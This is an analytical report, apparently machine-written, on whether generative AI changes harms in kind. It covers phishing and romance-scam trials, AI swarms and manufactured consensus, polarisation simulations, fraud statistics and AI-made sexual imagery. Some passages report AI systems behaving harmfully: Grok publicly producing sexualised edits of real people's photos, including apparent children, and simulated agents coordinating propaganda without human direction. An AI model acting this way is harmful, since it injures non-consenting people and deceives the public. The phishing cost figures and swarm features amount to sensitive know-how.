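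They expected the danger to grow as models improved and more people used chatbots. Models have since become more persuasive in the laboratory. If the lasting effect of a conversation doubled, the cost per voter would halve. Wider use has helped persuaders less than one might expect, because people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues, who cite these figures, found that about 0.7% of conversations on their own service concerned the midterms. They add that people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and therefore among the hardest to persuade.

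None of this work covers AI-written posts on social media, where a recommendation system chooses much of what people see. These posts can reach people who haven't started a conversation, but they still have to compete with everything else on the screen.

### Phishing tests on real inboxes

A phishing email arrives whether or not the recipient is interested in its topic. Researchers can test phishing fairly realistically by sending harmless emails and counting how many recipients click the link. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the click rates behind the break-even estimate for automated phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on the staff of a German university.

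| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 101 | 7,741 |
| Clicked a personalised AI email | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicked a human expert's targeted email | 54% | 24.2% |
| Clicked a generic email | 12% | about 4% |
| Cost of an AI email | about 4 cents | about 3 cents |
| Time to research and write one by hand | about 34 minutes | 7 minutes |

The click rates differ so much partly because the studies tested different people. Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so a message about their research interests was no surprise. The university staff were at work, had regular training and had been warned about a phishing exercise. The models also differed. Heiding and colleagues used a leading commercial model of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used smaller models that an attacker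 could run privately.

The tie between AI and human experts in the smaller trial may be partly an accident. Each group had only about 25 people, and 11 of the 24 human-written emails displayed their links differently by mistake. Of the people who received those 11, 72% clicked, while the rate for the other 13 works out to about 38%. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an earlier trial with 112 people, in which GPT-4's emails got 37% of recipients to click and emails that followed an expert method got 74%. AI seems to have narrowed the gap since then, but these trials are too small to show by how much.

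The larger trial gives better evidence on personalisation, but its main comparison overstates the benefit. Czybik and colleagues report that personalised AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones. But they could personalise emails only for staff with public information online, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. When they sent generic emails to a few hundred staff who did have public information, about 5% to 7% clicked. Among similar people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

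More information about the target didn't make the emails more effective. Staff with the longest AI-written profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. When the models had a lot of material, their emails drifted away from the specific facts. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 American workers saw simulated phishing emails that drew on increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The share who said they would click rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only their workplace to 43.0% when it included a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were fake, so these percentages don't predict real clicks. Details could also backfire. When participants explained their judgements, a third of their comments about personal details were negative, usually because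 a detail was wrong or didn't fit how their workplace operated.

In the larger trial, emails written by human experts had a higher click rate than AI emails (24.2% compared with 10%), but AI was far cheaper per click. An AI email cost 3 cents, so each click cost about 30 cents. An expert spent seven minutes on each email, which costs about 26 cents at the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, or about $4 at the American average. Each click therefore cost between $1.08 and about $17. The expert needed nearly 12 hours to produce 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In the same time, one graphics processor could produce more than 900 emails, enough for about 93 clicks.

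The two trials are good field evidence that a scarce input has stopped limiting a harm, which is one of the five tests for a change in kind. It is now practical for attackers to research everyone who has a page on a staff website. The evidence covers only the first stage of the attack, getting the victim to click. A click does no harm until the attacker uses it to obtain a password or a payment, and neither trial measured how often that would happen.

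### A week of false friendship

Romance-baiting is harder to test than phishing because it takes much longer. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, ten of the 22 volunteers installed the app that the AI partner suggested, and four installed the one that the human partner suggested. The volunteers sent the AI partner between 70% and 80% of their messages. A few suspected that it was an AI system, but almost all of them accepted its excuses, such as an apology for being forgetful when it forgot someone's name.

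Although the conversations took place on WhatsApp over a week, the trial resembled a laboratory experiment in that the researchers asked volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real scammers lose most of their targets at the start, when a stranger has to decide whether to answer a "wrong number" text. The trial therefore measured how well AI builds trust once someone is talking to it, not how often it can start a conversation. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, but a real syndicate can keep going for months. The trial gives no cost per victim to compare with the phishing figures.

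Scanning for harmful language is unlikely to stop such conversations. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues. One of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues, and the messages it flagged in those dialogues were harmless. The early stages of a romance-baiting scam consist of friendly conversation, so no single message reveals the scam.

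### Why a scammer needs less exposure

If a political campaign and a scammer each contacted a million people, and 1% of them started a conversation with a chatbot, each would reach 10,000 people. A lasting five-point effect on those people would gain the campaign 500 votes, or 0.05% of the million. If the scammer succeeded with only one in a hundred and took $1,000 from each, 100 victims would lose a total of $100,000. The scammer would earn a good income despite the lower success rate, while the campaign would barely change the result.

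A political campaign has to persuade a noticeable share of the whole population, while a scammer can ignore everyone who doesn't respond. People who choose to discuss politics also tend to have firm opinions, whereas those who keep answering a scammer are the most promising targets, according to Herley's model.

An attacker who wants to enter an organisation's network may need only one success. Suppose 10% of recipients click and 2.35% of those clicks lead to a compromise, a rate that Heiding and colleagues borrow from marketing. Sending 1,000 emails, which costs about $30, would then give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success.

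These examples show why fraud can be profitable even when it reaches few people, but they don't show why it would damage a whole society. For that, scammers would have to reach a great many people. Criminals could already send messages in bulk for almost nothing before generative AI. AI mainly makes a message more likely to succeed once it arrives, and lets scammers keep up more conversations with the people who answer.

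Defenders can still reduce exposure by stopping messages before anyone reads them. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails. A language model may do much better. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails, and they put the cost of screening 1,000 emails at $3 to $9, depending on the model. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 genuine emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. An office would probably switch the filter off if it lost even 1% of genuine emails.

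## Simulations and group experiments on false consensus and polarisation

The persuasion experiments measured one person's opinion at a time, so they would miss a harm that arises from how people interact. For example, if fake accounts make a fringe proposal look popular, readers who oppose it may keep their opinions but stop arguing because they think they are outnumbered. A survey of individual opinions would show no change, although the public debate had changed a good deal. Researchers have to observe or simulate whole groups to study such effects.

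### How a minority can overturn a convention

A convention is a habit that people follow mainly because others do, such as greeting with a handshake. In models of committed minorities, some members of a group always use an alternative, while everyone else tries to match the people they meet. Once the minority is large enough, the whole group switches. Earlier estimates of the necessary share, from theory and observation, ranged from 10% to 40%.

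*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and saw a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

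In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, the attempt to introduce the new name failed in one group and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

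A simplified version of their model shows where a figure near 25% comes from. Suppose people remember their last 12 encounters and use whichever name came up more often, tossing a coin after a tie. Let C be the confederates' share of the group and x the share of all members using the new name. In a steady state,

x = C + (1 − C) × g(x),

where g(x) is the chance that the new name wins among 12 remembered encounters. At C = 20%, about 2% of the other members are using the new name at any time. At 24%, about 7% are. Just above 24%, the equation no longer has a solution in which most people keep the old name, because each convert exposes others to the new name and produces more converts. Centola and colleagues' own simulations put the tipping point at 24.3% in large groups.

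In this model, the new name would survive even if the confederates left, because everyone would remember hearing only that name. A change of convention can therefore meet the irreversibility test for a change in kind, which few other harms meet.

The experiment is good evidence that such tipping points exist among people, but much weaker evidence of where they lie in other settings. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in these small groups lay between the two. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. Their participants had no attachment to either name and were paid to agree. People who argue about abortion or immigration have strong views, and many would rather disagree with a stranger than change sides. The results probably apply best to matters where people want to fit in, such as how rude they can be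 in a discussion forum.

The relevant share is also a share of encounters, which on social media can differ greatly from the share of accounts. If fake accounts post ten times as often as real people, one fake account for every 30 real people would supply a quarter of all posts. That would take ten fake accounts in a forum of 300 people and more than 300,000 in a country with ten million users, and people would still have to see the posts. AI-run manipulation could therefore reach such a threshold in a small community long before it reached it in a whole country.

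### Tipping in groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Groups usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. The agents met in random pairs and each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but no information about the rest of the group. Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds with three of them.

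The groups also developed preferences that individual agents didn't have. When the choice was between Q and M, one model, Llama 3.1, chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn. By the third turn, after some successes and failures, it chose M 56.3% of the time. Successful matches on M then reinforced this preference. Someone who tested a single agent without any history would have concluded that the model had no preference.

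The researchers then introduced committed agents into groups that had already settled on a letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the group had settled on the letter that model preferred. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less preferred letter without any committed agents. Some of this variation may be due to the set-up, since the model that tipped at 2% was tested in larger groups and with a shorter memory than the others.

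Ashery and colleagues don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and the models are now old. But if changing the model or the letter can move the tipping point this far, the 25% threshold from the human experiment could easily be wrong for a different group of people or a different convention. The results apply more directly to systems in which many AI agents work together, where one compromised agent might change what all the others do.

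### AI swarms and false agreement

An AI swarm is a way to create a committed minority out of software. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared aims while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
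- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets, or networks of automated accounts, mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easy to detect because independent people rarely post identical text at the same time. Members of a swarm could each have their own history, slang and posting habits.

Schroeder and colleagues emphasise false consensus more than any other harm. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 30% of a forum's members support a proposal, and real members' comments reflect this. If fake accounts write two in every seven comments, all in favour, half of all comments will support the proposal even though no one has changed their mind. This apparent support may lead some real members to back the proposal or keep quiet. Readers are also likely to count the fake comments as separate evidence,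 although they all come from one operator.

Baronchelli's *When consensus becomes cheap* distinguishes misinformation, which changes what people believe about reality, from manufactured consensus, which changes what they believe about other people. Manufactured consensus would meet another of the tests for a change in kind, because it damages something new. Baronchelli also warns that people could dismiss genuine movements as fake, which would do damage even if few swarms existed. In October 2026, for example, viral posts about Germany's AfD party, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK claimed that strikes on the Russian company Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

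Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with the human-run Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI could remove. But the campaign's narrow reach was probably a large part of the problem. A swarm would do better only if its members won real followers or got the platform's ranking system to promote their posts. Russia may also have wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout wouldn't capture.

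### Detecting coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits of how they do it. Detectors would look at whether accounts act independently, so nobody would have to rule on whether each post is true. They also suggest simulating swarms to test the detectors, labelling suspicious posts, developing ways to prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing who that person is, and creating an international "AI Influence Observatory" to pool evidence. In BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder says the aim is to make manipulation too costly to be profitable.

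People in real movements also often post at the same time and borrow one another's phrases, and an attacker could train a swarm to imitate them. Even a good detector would wrongly flag many real people if swarm accounts were rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of real people. It would flag 900 swarm accounts and 1,980 real ones. A platform that suspended them all would silence about two real people for every swarm account it removed, so flags are better used to start an investigation than to suspend accounts automatically.

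### What observers had found by late 2026

Schroeder and colleagues document some parts of a swarm and project the rest. They cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US, and laboratory evidence that language models can change firmly held beliefs. They also cite a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. They project that thousands of personas could infiltrate communities, run millions of small experiments and gradually change a community's norms. The paper describes the ways a swarm could cause harm as conditional.

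Simulations suggest that AI agents can coordinate a propaganda campaign. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were assigned to promote a fictitious candidate, and they coordinated without human direction. A version with 500 agents gave consistent results. But in the 50-agent simulation, the other 40 users were also AI agents, so it could not show whether the campaign would influence people.

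In October 2026, two of the researchers behind the original swarm paper and a group of other specialists reviewed the evidence again, with a focus on Africa. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
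2. People direct many fake personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents respond to engagement and coordinate across accounts with less human supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones, because people provide local knowledge, access to accounts and credibility.

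The operations reported in 2026 seem to belong at the first two levels. Before Sweden's election in September, the non-profits Alliance4Europe and Trollrensics found 8,505 linked accounts on X based in Benin, most of which followed almost only Swedish users. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026), reports that the network had earlier targeted elections in the Netherlands and Hungary. It appeared to be a service for hire, and X had acted against fewer than 1% of the accounts documented earlier. The network had scale and persistence, but this doesn't establish that its accounts adapted by themselves or even used AI.

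Other operators faked popularity more directly. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of AI-made clips in which well-known actors seemed to attack Democrats. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank, and says the Iranian campaign included mass commenting.

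Most fake accounts still attract little attention. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication less slop* tracks Russian and Chinese networks, and VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* summarises its figures. The typical fake account got one like, reply or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, though about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers each. These figures fit the view that exposure is the main obstacle, but any such count would miss the best-hidden accounts. The lack of confirmed swarms is therefore reasonable evidence against large, clumsy ones but only weak evidence against small, careful ones.

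### Polarisation that doesn't reverse

Polarisation could be harder to undo than a false majority, which might disappear when the fake accounts do. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) simulated a legislature of 100 members, divided equally between two parties. Members start with random positions on ten issues, from −1 to +1, so the parties don't differ at first. At each step, one member reacts to another by moving closer on the issues or further away.

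The reaction depends on the distance D between them, which runs from 0 to 1:

D = β × (party difference) + (1 − β) × (issue difference).

Party difference is 0 within a party and 1 across parties, and β is the importance of party identity. The chance of moving closer is

1/(1 + e^(10(D − (1 − α)))),

where α is intolerance of disagreement. Suppose β = 0.5 and α = 0.3. Two members of opposing parties whose issue difference is 0.3 have a 62% chance of moving closer. If their issue difference grows to 0.6, the chance falls to 27%, and they will usually move further apart. Two members of the same party with an issue difference of 0.6 still have a 98% chance of moving closer. Disagreement between the parties therefore produces more disagreement, while each party becomes more uniform.

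In a simulation, Macy and colleagues slowly raised the importance of party identity and then lowered it again. With low intolerance (α = 0.1), the parties split suddenly and came back together only when party identity had fallen far below the level at which they had split, a pattern called hysteresis. With α = 0.3, they stayed apart even when the importance of party identity fell to zero, because by then they disagreed about so many issues that the disagreement alone kept them apart.

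The researchers also added a shared threat, such as a pandemic, on which everyone agreed at first. A threat that mattered enough to members reunited them, while a minor one became another source of conflict. For threats of intermediate importance, the result depended on how polarised the members already were and partly on chance, as two runs with identical settings ended in opposite ways.

Studies of real crises partly fit this result. *United or Divided?* reviews earlier work, including some studies which found that existing polarisation weakened the unifying effect of Covid. Seven decades of American opinion polls suggest that external threats usually unite people only briefly, although severe threats can have larger and longer effects. None of this shows that polarisation has passed a point of no return, since unity might fade after a crisis because ordinary political competition resumes.

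Other models contain similar thresholds. In *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) found a sharp transition between a society with weak political identities and one with strong, self-sustaining ones. In *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, high polarisation is also easier to enter than to leave. All three models build in some form of self-reinforcement, which makes their agreement less impressive. Macy and colleagues do not claim that their model can predict real events. It contains no AI or social media, and applying it to AI would require evidence that AI makes people less tolerant or more attached to a party, as well as an estimate of how much.

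### Echo chambers without complicated algorithms

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used language models to simulate 500 users of a simple platform. Each user had a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey, and could write posts, repost and follow others. Each user's feed showed five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

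The users quickly sorted themselves by party. Only about 8% of follow links crossed between groups, and the top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may arise from how people repost and follow, even without complex recommendation algorithms. But their basic platform promoted popular posts, which is a simple form of ranking, so a version that showed the newest posts instead is a better test. That version spread attention much more evenly, but users remained just as divided by party, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Of the six changes the researchers tried, promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced division most, raising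 cross-group links from about 8% to 13%.

The simulation tracks who follows and reposts whom, not whether anyone's views become more extreme. Its simulated users may also be caricatures. For example, a language model playing a 60-year-old Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than most real 60-year-old Republicans would. The researchers acknowledge that such models carry social biases and that the results are hard to validate.

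Other simulations give different results for the effect of algorithms. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), recommending accounts with similar opinions helps to create echo chambers. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), the effect depends on how people are assumed to react to opposing views. If contact only ever brings opinions closer, a neutral platform that doesn't sort users by opinion reduces polarisation, and the worst any platform can do is preserve existing divisions and hide them from users. If strong disagreement can also drive people apart, the neutral platform produces the most polarisation.

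Simulations can therefore show that a threshold is possible and which mechanisms would produce one, but they can't locate it in a real society unless someone first measures how often disagreement repels people, how much they copy one another and whom they meet. A more modest use is to choose which ideas to test in expensive trials with people, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) does.

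### How much polarisation does AI cause?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds.

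| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to such posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, 0–100 (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. That is a large change for one week, but both intervals come close to zero. The researchers measured these effects the day after the experiment, so they don't know whether they lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling and had disappeared by the final survey.

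The experiment provides much better evidence than the simulations that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents. It may also explain why earlier results were mixed. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in chronological order or reducing posts from like-minded sources. Those changes altered the feed in general, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts.

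But the hostile posts came from ordinary feeds, so the experiment provides little evidence about generative AI. At most, it shows what a machine-learning system can do by ranking existing posts. An operator who wanted the same effect from AI-written posts would have to match the "more hostile posts" condition, which added an average of about 11 posts to each person's feed every day. That would be very hard for fake accounts that struggle to get one reaction from dozens of posts. A platform's owner could do it easily by changing how existing posts are ranked.

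American politicians were also growing further apart decades before generative AI existed, so AI can't have started the process. AI may have contributed to it, but none of these studies estimates how much. The evidence is strongest for ranking systems, weaker for AI-written propaganda and weakest for autonomous swarms.

Even the field experiment's results may differ from the effect of changing everyone's feed at once, because it changed individual feeds while participants' friends and opponents went on using X as before. If everyone saw fewer hostile posts, people might also write fewer, which could increase the effect. Measuring this would require changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing them with others. Only the platforms could readily do that, and they have been restricting researchers' access.

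## Public records of fraud, sexual abuse imagery and overloaded institutions

Police forces, charities and public bodies record harm across whole countries, mostly without help from platforms. Their records could show whether the trend in a harm changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI became widely available. A large change in kind would probably show up in these records, but a change in trend wouldn't prove that AI was the cause or that the harm had changed in kind.

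### What Americans lost to fraud in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about online crime, mostly from Americans. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints in 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. The center also began counting complaints that mention AI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of the public published in June, gives a much larger total.

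| | FBI | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,008,597 complaints | Survey of 5,173 American adults |
| What counts | Online crime of any kind, including data theft and fraud against businesses | Scams that deceived a person into losing money |
| Losses in 2025 | $20.9 billion | About $68 billion (95% interval $33–114 billion) |
| Share involving AI | 2.2% of complaints, 4.3% of losses ($893 million) | 12% of scams |

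The totals differ mainly because few victims tell the federal government. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. The share was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. Without business email scams, the FBI's figure for online fraud is about $14.7 billion, or 22% of Gallup's total. That is close to the 20% reporting rate for large scams, which account for most of the money, so the two totals are compatible.

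Gallup's figure is also very uncertain. Gallup multiplied the share of adults who lost money to a scam (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). But that 5.8% is only about 300 respondents, so each represents roughly 52,000 adults. A single respondent who lost $100,000 would add about $5 billion to the national total.

A third estimate, $148 billion from the Consumer Federation of America, adds little. The federation's estimates for all losses, cryptocurrency losses and AI-enabled fraud, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), are each about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's numbers by a constant. That method can only repeat the FBI's trend, and it relies on the assumption that people report small and large losses equally often, which Gallup's results contradict.

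Survey results also vary with what they count. Gallup found that 24% of adults had lost money to a scammer during their adult lives. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that a poll that also counted lost personal information put the figure at about three in ten. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, included the fraudulent use of sensitive information and found 38%.

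### Why "AI-related" is a weak label

The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. This could include a complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme that used no AI. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in complaints with this label, and it is the kind of fraud in which criminals have most reason to advertise AI.

The label also misses many cases, because victims usually can't see how a scammer wrote a message. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT daily, yet only 2.7% of romance-fraud complaints and 6% of investment-fraud complaints mention AI. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved, and points out that complaints mentioning AI account for only $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment-fraud complaints. The FBI is probably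 right, but the gap would look the same if AI had played no part in the other cases.

Gallup's 12% relies on the judgement of victims and their relatives, and Gallup warns that they may find AI hard to detect. The figure comes from 472 people, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 9% to 15% plausible.

Even if every scam that involved AI were labelled correctly, the count could include scams that would have happened without it. A worker who uses ChatGPT to translate a message might otherwise have asked a bilingual colleague. Estimating the marginal risk would require knowing how many of the labelled scams would have failed, or never started, without the tool.

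### What earlier trends predict

Yearly totals over a long period can partly avoid the labelling problem, because a large enough effect of AI should appear in them. Losses reported to the FBI were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. They then rose to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. The table shows several trends from before ChatGPT through 2025.

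| If losses had continued to | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| rise by about $3 billion a year, as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion |
| grow by 38% a year, as in 2015–2022 | about $27 billion |
| grow by 57% a year, as in 2020–2022 | about $40 billion |
| **Actual losses** | **$20.9 billion** |

Reported losses are slightly above the straight line and well below both exponentials. Since 2022 they have grown by about 27% a year, which is fast but slower than before, with no upward break. The slowdown doesn't show that AI had no effect, because growth might have slowed even more without it. The pandemic boosted fraud by moving much of life online in 2020 and 2021, and nobody knows how quickly that boost would have worn off without AI.

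The breakdown by type of crime doesn't point to AI either. AI should help with business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment, because it can write fluent, well-researched emails. But losses stayed roughly flat, at $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025. Losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, but fewer than 1% of those complaints mention AI. Either almost all the complaints that involved AI fail to mention it, or something else caused the rise.

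Changes in reporting could produce a trend on their own. Complaints to the FBI rose by about 17% in 2025. If the share of victims who complain had risen from 13% to about 15%, that would explain the whole increase with no rise in crime. Such a change is quite possible. In Gallup's survey, 58% of the people who gave reasons for not reporting a scam said they were unsure where to report it, so a good publicity campaign might have a large effect. Complaints and losses also don't always move together. In 2024 complaints fell slightly while losses rose by a third, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), and only about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints involved an actual loss.

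### Looking for the scam compounds in the figures

The FBI blames most cryptocurrency investment fraud on criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. It says AI lets investment scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models described a scam operation, apparently in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to help with staff schedules, desk assignments and accounts as well as scam content.

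If AI makes each worker more productive, the break-even model predicts that syndicates will pursue people with less money to lose, so the average loss should fall. The FBI's data on this are inconclusive. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell from about $139,000 to $117,000. But for investment fraud of all kinds, most of which involves cryptocurrency, the average was $115,500 in 2023, $137,000 in 2024 and $118,500 in 2025, so 2024 may have been an unusual year. The data are also poorly suited to detecting a rise in small scams, because victims so rarely report them.

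The data show one way that fraud leads to more fraud. In a recovery scam, criminals contact people who have already lost money and offer to get it back for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, although some of that money may have been lost in the earlier scam. Some criminals posed as the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which could make victims less willing to use it. The figures contain no evidence linking this cycle to AI.

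On the five tests, fraud counts as amplification, and a change in kind is unproven. The interviews suggest that language skills and labour limit scammers less than they did, but the public totals can't confirm this. The totals also don't record which checks victims tried, so they can't show whether defences are failing together. Recovery scams create a feedback loop, but on this evidence it is too weak to have caused a jump. Victims suffer the same kinds of loss as before, and nothing suggests that fraud would stay at its current level if the pressure eased.

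### Sexual imagery made without consent

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok replied in public with edited pictures, many of them showing women in bikinis or underwear. In January 2026 a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

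The group's researchers randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. The estimate for children rests on 101 images in that sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure is harder to interpret as a measure of harm because it includes adults in swimwear, and the researchers couldn't tell from the finished images how many showed real people who hadn't consented.

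Governments reacted within two weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. This fits the definition of a harm threshold. But the images' visibility may have mattered as much as their number, since private "nudify" services had been producing such images for years and had drawn much less reaction.

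The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, reported an even steeper rise in the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse it found, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Over the same period, its confirmed reports of abuse material of all kinds rose by only 7%, to 312,030.

A 265-fold increase is weak evidence of a break when the starting number is 13. Video generators improved a great deal in 2025, and gradual improvement can cause a sudden rise in the number of videos that pass for real. The count also depends on where the charity's analysts look. In 2023 they found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month, and judged about 3,000 of the 11,000 they examined to be criminal. One additional forum could therefore change a year's figures. Still, the analysts did find these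 videos, and it is reasonable to conclude that a kind of abuse material that hardly existed in 2024 was in regular production a year later.

### Whether removing the need for skill changed the harm

Faking a convincing nude photograph used to take hours of work and skill with editing software, but it had become easy well before the Grok episode. In 2020 the security company Sensity reported that users of a bot on the messaging app Telegram had created and shared fake nude images of more than 100,000 women. Grok removed the remaining effort, because users no longer had to find a specialist service. The result also appeared under the victim's own post, where friends and colleagues could see it.

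This harm meets the scarce-input test more clearly than fraud does, because a teenager with a grudge and no technical knowledge can now cause it. It also meets the test about defences. People used to be able to protect themselves fairly well by never taking or sharing an intimate picture, but that now does little to protect anyone whose face is online. This defence has failed for nearly everyone at once, which is a bigger change than if it had started to fail a little more often.

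Sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more, might be the next harm to change in this way. The FBI says the criminal usually persuades the victim to send a picture first. With AI, the criminal could make one from a holiday photograph. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. Extortion complaints rose from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024, then levelled off at 89,129 in 2025. Only 2% of extortion complaints mention AI, so if AI caused the rise, few victims noticed.

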